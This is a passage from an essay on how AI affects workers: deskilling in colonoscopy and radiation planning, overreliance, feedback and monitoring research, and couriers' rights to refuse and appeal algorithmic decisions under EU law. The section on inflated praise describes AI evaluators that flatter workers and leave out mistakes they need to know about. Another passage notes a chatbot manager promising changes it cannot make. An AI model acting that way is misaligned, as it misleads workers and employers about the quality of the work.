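Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
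|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of those who had found fewer polyps than average at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's figure.

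This result doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The estimate for this group is also imprecise. By the usual formula, the data are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

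The Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed a hospital in Yokohama for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over that time, doctors did not start to find fewer adenomas in the rooms without AI. This is evidence that alternating between aided and unaided work does not always make people worse at unaided work. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

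*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Better evidence would require a different design. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing everyone on comparable cases without it. Every team would eventually get the tool, but at any moment some would have used it for longer than others. Researchers could then separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, such as a busy winter.

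### Evidence from other occupations

Outside colonoscopy, much of the evidence comes from workers' own accounts. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 professionals at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved slightly. But a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and a specialist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two.

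By the ninth month, at least three of the planning specialists said they had become slower at working by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI, the staff took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and had no measurement from before the AI arrived, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. The complaints are still worth taking seriously, because the problem could not have shown up in the hospital's figures for speed and quality.

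In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one recruiter no longer wanted to read résumés by hand, and a junior recruiter said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Others had used it to learn new things. Someone who dislikes reading résumés may still do it well, so such interviews can't show that recruiters have lost skill.

The clearest case of forgetting involves an automated system without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used the system for more than a decade. By the time their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Losing a skill is much more plausible over ten years than over three months, but the study covered a single group of accountants.

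### Getting people to think before they agree

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

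Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, started from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. For Ruth, a link to the exact line that records the payment would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the AI is confident, because she could check the payment in a few seconds, while checking the paragraph might take as long as doing the case herself.

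Later experiments suggest that such measures are better at preventing harm than at building skill. In the exercise-choice experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2024), people who decided first learned no more than people who were given a good explanation, and the Berlin students gained nothing by waiting for their tutor. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to help people decide what to hand over to a chatbot. People who got the feedback handed over less, and when they later worked alone, they did about as well as people who had never had the chatbot, but no better.

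Deciding first also leaves a useful record of what the worker would have done without the AI. If Ruth enters her own decision before the AI's appears, the shop can compare the two every week without taking the AI away. But the record may understate her skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which people detected less when they expected help from a computer. Ruth might likewise give a hasty first answer if she knows the AI will correct it.

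The most direct remedy is to practise without the AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduling such practice during routine work or in simulations. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Some of the radiation staff had already found their own ways to practise. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another team guessed what it would produce before running it, with a coffee for the closest guess. Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether these habits preserved anyone's skill, but people will probably resent a game they invented less than a compulsory delay.

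When one of the radiation staff asked for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." A department that made one plan in twenty by hand would give up only about a twentieth of the time it has saved, so it would still be about 14 percent faster than before. The greater risk may be to patients, who would get worse plans if the AI plans better than people do. Staff could avoid this by practising on old cases, or by running the AI afterwards as a check.

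### Whether pressure makes overreliance worse

Allan Tucker, another scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a professional who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing with the AI may seem safer. The recruiting director Lee and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure.

Suppose Ruth loses ten points from her performance score if she wrongly overrules the AI, but only one if she follows wrong advice, because she can blame the system. To protect her score, she should overrule it only when she is more than 91 percent sure that it is wrong (10 ÷ 11). With equal penalties, she would overrule it whenever she thought it was more likely wrong than right. The unequal penalties will lead her to approve many recommendations she thinks are probably wrong, and her overreliance will look like poor judgement even though her judgement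 is fine. Over time she may stop forming a view at all, since she can seldom act on it.

This is an inference from incentives. None of the experiments described so far compared overreliance under a supportive and a controlling AI. Pressure could also have the opposite effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had more to gain from a correct answer, so a demanding employer who rewards accuracy might get more careful checking. The salespeople Pachidi and colleagues studied ignored a model they distrusted and pretended to use it, which can lead to underreliance. The effect of pressure probably depends largely on whether the employer punishes workers for making mistakes or for disagreeing with the AI.

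A supportive style also carries a risk, because an AI that always gives considerate, well-phrased reasons may be more persuasive when it is wrong. In the exercise-choice experiment, contrastive explanations helped people learn but did not make them any better at rejecting bad advice.

Ehsan and colleagues tried to make disagreement easier by adding a feature that showed staff how their coworkers had changed earlier plans, and why. Only clinicians could see these records, and the hospital kept them apart from its performance data. The staff considered this safe enough to use. A similar log would help Ruth only if her manager didn't use it to count how often she disagreed. A formal right to overrule the AI would be of little use to her if using it lowered her score.

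### Which skills are worth keeping

Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every lost skill as a harm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can focus on something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They think it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI breaks down or gives misleading results.

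The argument is sound in principle, but Budzyń and colleagues measured only the decline in what the Polish doctors found. Van de Sande and colleagues write that the study shows reallocation already happening, but the study contains no evidence that the doctors got better at anything else. A company that wants to justify the loss of one skill by the growth of another should measure both skills.

How much a skill is worth keeping depends partly on how often people will have to work without the AI and how much harm they could do without the skill. Ruth can let her mental arithmetic go, because calculators almost never fail and she would notice an absurd total. But she still needs to be able to read warehouse records, both to work during an outage and to catch the AI's mistakes on an ordinary day. As AI becomes more reliable, outages and mistakes should become rarer, which weakens the case for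 keeping the skill. But Ruth will also get less practice at handling them, so she may be less prepared when one occurs.

Tucker outlines the same disagreement in medicine. One side asks why it matters that doctors have become worse at finding cancers alone if AI finds more overall. The other replies that an AI's mistakes can affect many patients, so someone has to be able to notice them. This is a reason to preserve the skill in enough people to audit the system and train others, but not necessarily in every doctor.

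Some of the radiation staff feared becoming "button-pushers", partly because of safety and partly because they had spent years acquiring a skill they were proud of. An employer can reasonably decide that it no longer needs everyone to plan treatments by hand, but the skill may still help a worker find another job or be the reason she likes her current one.

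## Evaluating work: feedback, scores and monitoring

Ruth's performance score can make it risky for her to overrule the AI, however politely it speaks to her. But an evaluation may also be the most useful thing the AI gives her, since she may not know that she has been paying some customers twice. Cognitive evaluation theory, a part of self-determination theory, deals with rewards, deadlines and evaluations. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, explain that each of these events has an informational aspect, which tells a person how well she is doing, and a controlling aspect, which makes her feel that she is working to satisfy somebody else. Her interest in the work grows or shrinks depending on which aspect stands out to her.

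### One low score, two reviews

If the AI reviewed Ruth's refunds for May in a controlling style, it might write: "Your score for May is 58, and you should be at 75. You paid nine of your 200 refunds after the warehouse had already paid them. Seven times you failed to look at the line below the return date, where the payment was clearly shown. You answered customers in three hours on average, as you should, since the limit is four. Your standing is now at risk. If you score below 75 again in June, you will have to explain yourself to your manager."

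An informational review can use the same facts: "Your score for May is 58, below the target of 75, because you paid nine of your 200 refunds after the warehouse had already paid them. In seven of those cases the payment was on the line below the return date, so checking that line first would prevent most of these mistakes. You answered customers in three hours on average, and the limit is four, so you have time for the check. If June is also below 75, you will have a meeting with your manager. Do any of the nine cases look wrong to you, or is something making the records hard to read?"

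The informational review is as strict as the controlling one. It gives the same score, lists the same nine mistakes and mentions the same meeting, but it also explains what went wrong and what to do about it. The controlling review praises Ruth, but "as you should" turns the praise into a reminder that she is under orders. If Ruth really could lose her job after a second bad month, the informational review would have to include that too, because leaving it out would hide a penalty from her. Neither review explains how nine mistakes become a score of 58, so Ruth can't tell whether avoiding seven of them would bring her up to 75.

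### The dispute over rewards

Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from experiments on rewards. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward. Once the reward has ended, researchers see whether they choose to carry on. Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pooled 128 experiments, 101 of which measured this free choice. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who received each kind of reward and people who didn't. A negative number means that the rewarded people later chose the activity less.

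| What people received | Effect on free choice | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | 21 |
| A reward they had not expected | +0.01 | 9 |
| A reward for doing the activity at all | −0.40 | 55 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | 32 |
| A reward for doing it well, when some people got less than the maximum | −0.88 | 6 |

Praise increased interest on average, but the effect depended on its style. In the five experiments that varied the style, informational praise raised intrinsic motivation by 0.66 standard deviations and controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. Five experiments aren't many, and the margins of error are wide (0.28 to 1.03 for informational praise and −0.82 to −0.07 for controlling praise), but both exclude zero.

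Cameron and Pierce found in a 1994 meta-analysis that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, and told teachers they had no reason to resist incentive systems. Eisenberger and Cameron later called the harm largely a myth. Deci and colleagues, who reached almost the opposite conclusion, object that Cameron and Pierce mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, sometimes measured interest while the reward was still on offer, chose unsuitable comparison groups, and discarded about 20 percent of the results as outliers. Deci and colleagues discarded about 4 percent. The boring tasks probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement, because every harmful effect on free choice remained when Deci and colleagues included them.

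One limit of their result is that all rewards together had about zero effect on how interested people said they were. The main analysis also covered only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting, and few people would check warehouse records out of interest. The experiments measured interest, while an employer may care more about output. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, treats intrinsic motivation and incentives as working together. This fits Hagger and McAnally Star's finding that people who work for external reasons perform slightly better, if anything.

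The figure of −0.88 seems the most relevant to performance scores. Deci and colleagues think it comes closest to real life, where a bonus for the top fifth of staff implies that the other four-fifths weren't good enough. But the comparison groups in those six experiments got no feedback, so the figure combines the effect of the reward with the effect of the bad news. In three other experiments, the comparison group got the same bad news without any reward, and adding the reward made no significant difference. Three experiments are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that the bad news caused much of the harm. If so, the shop couldn't make a score of 58 harmless just by separating it from Ruth's bonus.

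### When feedback lowers performance

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. People who got feedback performed 0.41 standard deviations better on average, which puts the typical person with feedback ahead of about two-thirds of those without it. But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons, although psychologists had assumed for much of the twentieth century that it almost always helps. Sampling error doesn't explain this, and neither does whether the feedback was positive or negative, since both kinds had similar effects on average.

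Two years later, Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* attributed many of the failures to what feedback leads people to think about. People try to close the gap between their results and their goals, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once. If the AI tells Ruth about the line below the return date, she will probably think about warehouse records. If it tells her that her standing is at risk, she will probably think about herself, which leaves less attention for the records and may upset her. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped less when it contained destructive criticism or praise. It also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need it tend to benefit least. They recommend giving feedback only with clear goals.

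The result for praise can be consistent with Deci and colleagues' finding that praise increases interest, because the two meta-analyses measured different outcomes and a person can enjoy an activity more without getting better at it. An AI might improve both interest and performance somewhat by praising the work instead of the worker. For example, telling Ruth that her quick replies leave her time to check each record gives her information she can use, while calling her a star performer mostly makes her think about whether she is one.

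### Telling workers that the feedback comes from an AI

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of an AI's feedback from the effect of knowing where it came from. They studied 265 employees at a financial company who phoned borrowers about overdue loans. The employees, who were about 20 years old on average and still on probation, each made 100 calls a day for a month. Every day, either an AI system or one of six experienced managers reviewed five of each employee's calls. The employee then got an email that quoted each mistake and suggested what to say instead. The company chose at random whether to tell employees that the feedback came from the AI or from a manager, regardless of which had produced it.

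| Who produced the feedback | What the company told the employee | Average collected per day (local currency) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |

Employees who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9 percent more than those who got a manager's. Employees who believed an AI had reviewed them collected 5.4 percent less than those who believed a manager had. The gain from AI feedback is therefore smaller when a company tells its staff the truth about who reviewed them. Employees who knew their feedback came from the AI collected about 7 percent more than those who knew theirs came from a manager.

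The AI seems to have helped by being more thorough. Its average email listed about 24 mistakes, compared with about 11 in a manager's, and it made nearly two suggestions per mistake, while managers made about one. By the fourth week, employees with AI feedback had corrected more of their first-week mistakes, though this is partly because the AI had pointed out more of them. In the earlier experiments by Luo and colleagues, the lowest-ranked sales agents were overwhelmed by an AI's feedback. The beginners in this study coped with feedback on about two dozen mistakes a day, perhaps because each one came with a replacement they could read out on the next call.

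Employees who thought the feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues describe these reactions as psychological bias, because the AI's feedback was better and the company was using it to help staff, not to replace them. The distrust was mistaken, but the worry seems reasonable, since the paper also mentions that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI.

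They also found that the harm from disclosure was clear only among employees who had been at the company for about three months or less, and they suggest giving AI feedback to experienced staff and a manager's feedback to beginners. But nobody in the experiment had been there for more than seven months, so it is weak evidence of how someone like Ruth would react. Beginners also did better with the AI's feedback even when they knew its source, so the results are no reason to deny it to them altogether.

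The highest earnings came from employees whom the company had misled into thinking that a manager wrote the AI's feedback. But an employee who doesn't know that software is judging her can't allow for the mistakes software tends to make, and if she finds out, she has good reason to distrust later feedback too. The company could instead try to reduce employees' worry, for example by promising not to use the recordings to train a replacement, if it can keep that promise.

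In this company, the human resources department made all decisions about promotion and dismissal, so the feedback was only for training. Employees might react worse to an AI that could also dismiss them. The system also predated today's language models, and compared call transcripts with a bank of recommended phrases. A language model can explain why a sentence was a mistake and answer questions about it, which should make its feedback more informational. Since the reasons it gives may not be the true ones, it should also quote the exact passage, as the emails did, so that the employee can check the criticism herself.

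### Criticism from an AI and from a person

Research on human managers doesn't show whether the same controlling message feels different when it comes from a machine. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested a similar question in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In one experiment, 117 people at an American university came up with ideas for a theme park over Zoom. Some believed a research assistant was watching them, and the others believed an AI was, though the "AI" was only a Zoom account with that name. After three minutes, participants got a written message saying they weren't producing enough ideas, regardless of how many they had produced. They then each worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

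People who thought an AI was watching came up with 6.2 ideas on average, compared with 7.7 for the others. They rated their autonomy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6. About 12 percent of them complained about the surveillance afterwards, while nobody in the other group did. An earlier experiment with 157 students had similar results, but the research assistant in that experiment delivered the criticism in person, so differences in manner could have affected the results.

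Schlund and Zitek interpret the drop in ideas as resistance, a way for people to regain a sense of control. However, people who felt less autonomous did not produce fewer ideas, so that feeling doesn't explain the drop. One participant in the earlier experiment complained that the AI's message made the situation "more stressful and less creative", and stress could reduce the number of ideas even if people had no wish to resist. The experiments didn't include a supportive message, so they can't show whether encouragement loses some of its effect when it comes from an AI.

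Schlund and Zitek suspect that people feel less free under an AI because they doubt it can take their circumstances into account. They therefore behave in ways it can't misread. A student whose exams were monitored by software said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) also treats lost context as central to why workers comply with surveillance, change it or resist it. The paper draws on a survey of 435 European workers on online platforms, who answered questions three times. If the AI marks Ruth down for spending 40 minutes with one customer, she needs a way to add that the customer had just lost her husband, and the AI has to take the note into account.

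The results seem to contradict the experiment in Alibaba's warehouse, where workers preferred a machine's assignments to a person's and worked faster. But handing out picking lists doesn't require understanding anyone's circumstances, and the workers there had some reason to suspect a person of favouritism. Judging work usually requires more context, so people may reasonably prefer software to assign their work and a person to evaluate it.

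### Monitoring for development and for discipline

Schlund and Zitek also asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that the company did this to evaluate their performance, and others that it did so to give them feedback for their development. Either an algorithm or a person would do the analysis.

| Purpose | Who analyses the calls | Felt autonomy (out of 7) | Intention to quit (higher means stronger) |
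|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm listened, and it mattered more for the algorithm than for the person. When the aim was development, the algorithm was no worse than a person and may have been slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) suggest that this may be because people mind tracking less when they think no human is watching and when they experience it as feedback. Ruth, for example, might be happy to let a program count her double payments if nobody else saw the number.

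Even so, people in the most favourable condition rated their autonomy below the middle of the scale. They were also imagining a job and had only the company's stated purpose to judge by, whereas workers in a real job would soon find out whether that purpose was true.

Research on actual monitoring gives employers some reason to be open about its purpose. Siegel's dissertation describes earlier research as finding mostly harm to employees' well-being and attitudes, but gains in performance. But in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any increase in performance. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

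Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research for employers, reports that monitoring tends to harm job satisfaction more when companies use it to punish workers. Some of that difference may have other causes, since a company that uses monitoring data to punish workers may also treat them badly in other ways.

Employers can use the same recordings to help workers improve and to discipline them. A shop might tell Ruth that it reviews her refunds only to help her improve, then bring out six months of reviews when it wants to cut her pay. Until then, the promise would make her feel more autonomous without giving her any more discretion. The shop could make the promise more credible by showing the reviews only to her, deleting them after a month, and checking a small sample of refunds instead of recording everything she does. The financial company in Tong and colleagues' experiment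 and the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied both kept some separation between the two uses.

The shop would still need to judge Ruth's work sometimes, and it may have to act if a review reveals fraud. It could assess her separately, using dates and criteria she knows in advance, and tell her from the start which discoveries it would not keep private. The shop would have less data for deciding on pay, but Ruth would have less reason to hide mistakes or avoid difficult cases the rest of the year, so the coaching might work better.

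### Inflated praise

An AI evaluator can also fail by being too generous. Suppose it gives Ruth 88 for May and writes, "Fantastic month! Your customers are lucky to have you." She feels no pressure and may enjoy the message, but she doesn't know about the nine double payments and will probably make more. If the shop finds them and reduces her bonus, she can fairly complain that she got no warning in her reviews.

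Language models are prone to this failure because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they have done well. An employer could easily make the problem worse by choosing the evaluator that its staff rate most highly. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review by Ammons for similarly treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. If workers are like the students in the Turkish school, who misjudged how much they had learned from a chatbot, their own sense of their progress wouldn't correct the error either.

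Flattery can also be controlling. "I knew I could count on you, you're the only one who never says no to a late shift" is warm and positive, but it makes it harder for Ruth to refuse next time. It is much closer to the controlling praise in Deci and colleagues' five experiments than to useful information about her work.

Holding back some criticism can make sense, because bad news can lower people's interest and a beginner who gets a long list of faults may give up. But in a study by Tong and colleagues, employees did better with feedback that listed twice as many mistakes, so criticism doesn't necessarily discourage people if it comes with a remedy. An AI can discuss only a beginner's most important mistake without flattering her, provided it tells her that there are others and lets her see them.

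The shop could test its evaluator with 50 old refunds that include ten known double payments. If the AI finds only three, it can't read the records well enough to evaluate anyone's work. If it finds all ten but mentions only three in the review, it is leaving out mistakes the worker needs to know about. The shop could then run the same refunds again with a note that the worker is new, upset or a friend of the manager. The AI might reasonably change its wording for a new or upset worker, but the score and the number of mistakes reported should stay the same.

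## Refusing, overriding and appealing an AI's direction

An AI can word its messages considerately and still leave a worker almost no say. Suppose a delivery platform sends Nadia, a bicycle courier, this message: "Would you like to take one more parcel? No problem at all if you'd rather go home!" She has accepted 80 of her 100 offers this month, and couriers who fall below 80 percent choose their shifts last. Declining this parcel would put her below that threshold, and she would probably be left with the least popular shifts next month.

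Another platform might write "Parcel to Mill Lane by 18:00", with no greeting or reason, but keep no record of who turns parcels down. Nadia may dislike the message, but she can ignore it. To give her more discretion, the first platform would have to change its rule, not just its wording, for example by not counting refusals at the end of a shift.

### From an instruction to a reversal

A worker who objects to an instruction or decision may need to see the reason for it, decline or change it, reach a human, and have the decision reversed, and any of these steps can fail.

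A reason is useful to Nadia only if it contains something she can dispute. She can't dispute a message that she "did not meet our quality standards", but if the platform tells her that she took 19 minutes too long on 4 May, she can reply that the bridge was closed.

Workers can't freely refuse an AI's direction when refusing carries a penalty. Human Rights Watch interviewed platform workers in a dozen countries, and *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. Software may also penalize workers regardless of why they refused. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

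Nadia would often rather change an instruction than refuse it. She may be happy to deliver all ten parcels but want to drop off the heaviest one first. An app with only "accept" and "decline" buttons doesn't let her do this. A language-model manager lets her type the request, but it may reply "Of course!" even when it has no access to the routing software.

She may then look for a human and find that the support line is another chatbot, or that the person who answers can read her file but not change it. If she earns €70 a day and works five days a week, a two-week suspension costs her €700. Even if her appeal succeeds, the platform may restore her account without making up the lost pay or giving back her place in the queue for shifts.

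Refusing, overriding and appealing matter for different decisions. When Nadia has thirty seconds to accept a parcel, she has no time to appeal, so she needs to be able to decline it or change the route. She needs an appeal if the platform closes her account, because she then has no parcels to decline.

### When people can override the software

Employers have reason to limit overrides because the software may be right. Experiments suggest that the harm from overriding it depends on what information the person has that the software lacks.

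*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examines why people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse, and whether letting them adjust its forecasts helps. In the first of its three studies, participants predicted how well high-school students had done in a standardised test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They chose between using their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentile points. The participants who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because more of them used the model.

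The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In another study, about 70 percent of people chose the model whether they could adjust it by ten points or only by two, compared with just under half of those who couldn't adjust it at all. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily much. An employer could use this finding to help workers accept good advice, but could also make them more willing to follow a system by giving them a control that does very little. A courier who can move her start time by five minutes may feel better about the schedule, but she still can't collect her son from school. Participants could also reject the model entirely, which many workers can't do.

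Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how overrides affected profits at a car parts retailer. The company used a data-driven tool to decide what to stock, but let its merchants overrule it in case they had information the tool lacked. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, though they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on older products. This is probably because the tool had much less sales history for the newer parts. A company with these results could keep the merchants' discretion over new products and limit it elsewhere.

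*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers improved the software's forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when other people pressured them or they had the wrong incentives. So some bad overrides may reflect how a company treats its managers more than their judgment.

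Software tells packers in Alibaba's warehouses which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which made packing slower on average. But they distinguish two kinds of departure. Sometimes the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. She might see, for example, that a coat will fold. At other times the prescribed arrangement is so fiddly that she takes a larger box.

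Sun and colleagues wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than trying to make the packers obey. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and the average packing time by 4.5 percent. Packers could depart from their instructions in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had more or less freedom, but it does show that a company can learn from disobedience. If Alibaba had punished every departure, the packers might have hidden them or struggled with the small boxes, and the company would have had less to learn from.

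Software can also screen overrides. At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set most prices and managers can overrule them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found in two field experiments that some overrides helped the company and others hurt it. In one experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, software blocked the overrides it predicted would do badly. This may suit pricing, where the company can soon see what sold. It would be a poor way to handle a courier's objection to an icy road, because a second algorithm would decide whether she could overrule the first.

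A dispute at Amazon in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell good overrides from bad ones without an experiment. Warehouse managers had been bypassing a system that told them where to put their staff. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, they complained that it recommended cutting staff after a brief lull and pulled people away from urgent work. Amazon planned to enforce use of the system more strictly. One manager asked whether the system understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was better at a certain job than a small woman of 67. The manager may have watched both of them do it, but someone prejudiced against older women might say the same thing, so Amazon would have good reason to ask for more than a manager's word. Before deciding that the problem was disobedience, it could compare results in areas where managers followed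 the system with results in areas where they didn't.

All of these studies measure losses to the business, mostly in profit, time or accuracy, but more than that is at stake when a worker refuses. A courier may be right to refuse a dangerous road even if the delivery arrives twenty minutes late.

### Automatic deactivation

Gig workers have the most to lose when a platform deactivates them by closing or suspending their account. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. These figures are self-reported, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The cleared group also leaves out workers who were wrongly deactivated but gave up without appealing. Even so, a system that is wrong anywhere near that often shouldn't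 close accounts by itself.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over how it deactivated drivers' accounts in Europe between 2018 and 2022. With limited exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, forbids companies from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect people. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example after a long detour. The authority found that it also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

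Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling.

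The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, whose association went to the regulator in 2020. They waited six years for a decision, and the fine doesn't compensate them. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a separate claim for damages. The law got Uber to change its system, but a driver who needs to pay this month's rent can't rely on a process like this.

### A legal minimum in Europe

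The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific than the GDPR and gives workers a quicker way to object. It covers people who work through digital platforms, so it would apply to Nadia but not to Ruth, who handles refunds for an ordinary shop. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person the worker can discuss it with.

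If Nadia asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a properly reasoned reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. The directive also allows two weeks for the correction, but counts them from the adoption of the decision. If that means the original suspension, the correction could be due before the reply. For example, if Nadia asks for a review on the tenth day after her suspension, the platform could reply on the 24th day, ten days after the correction was due.

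The directive also requires platforms to disclose the main factors their systems take into account and how much each one counts, so Nadia should be able to find out whether refusals affect her shifts. It forbids platforms to punish anyone for complaining, but it contains no general right to turn down work without a penalty. The closest provision bans the use of automated systems to put "undue pressure" on workers. It covers only those with an employment relationship, so self-employed couriers have less protection when they decline a parcel than when they lodge a complaint about it.

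A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed such a law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied in part. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. Germany's upper house had urged the government to produce one before the deadline, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*. Unions also fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws, according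 to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

For now, Nadia's rights depend on where she cycles. In Tallinn she can cite a national law. In Berlin she can still use the GDPR if software alone suspends her account, but no national law gives her the right to a reply within two weeks, as the directive requires.

### California's second attempt

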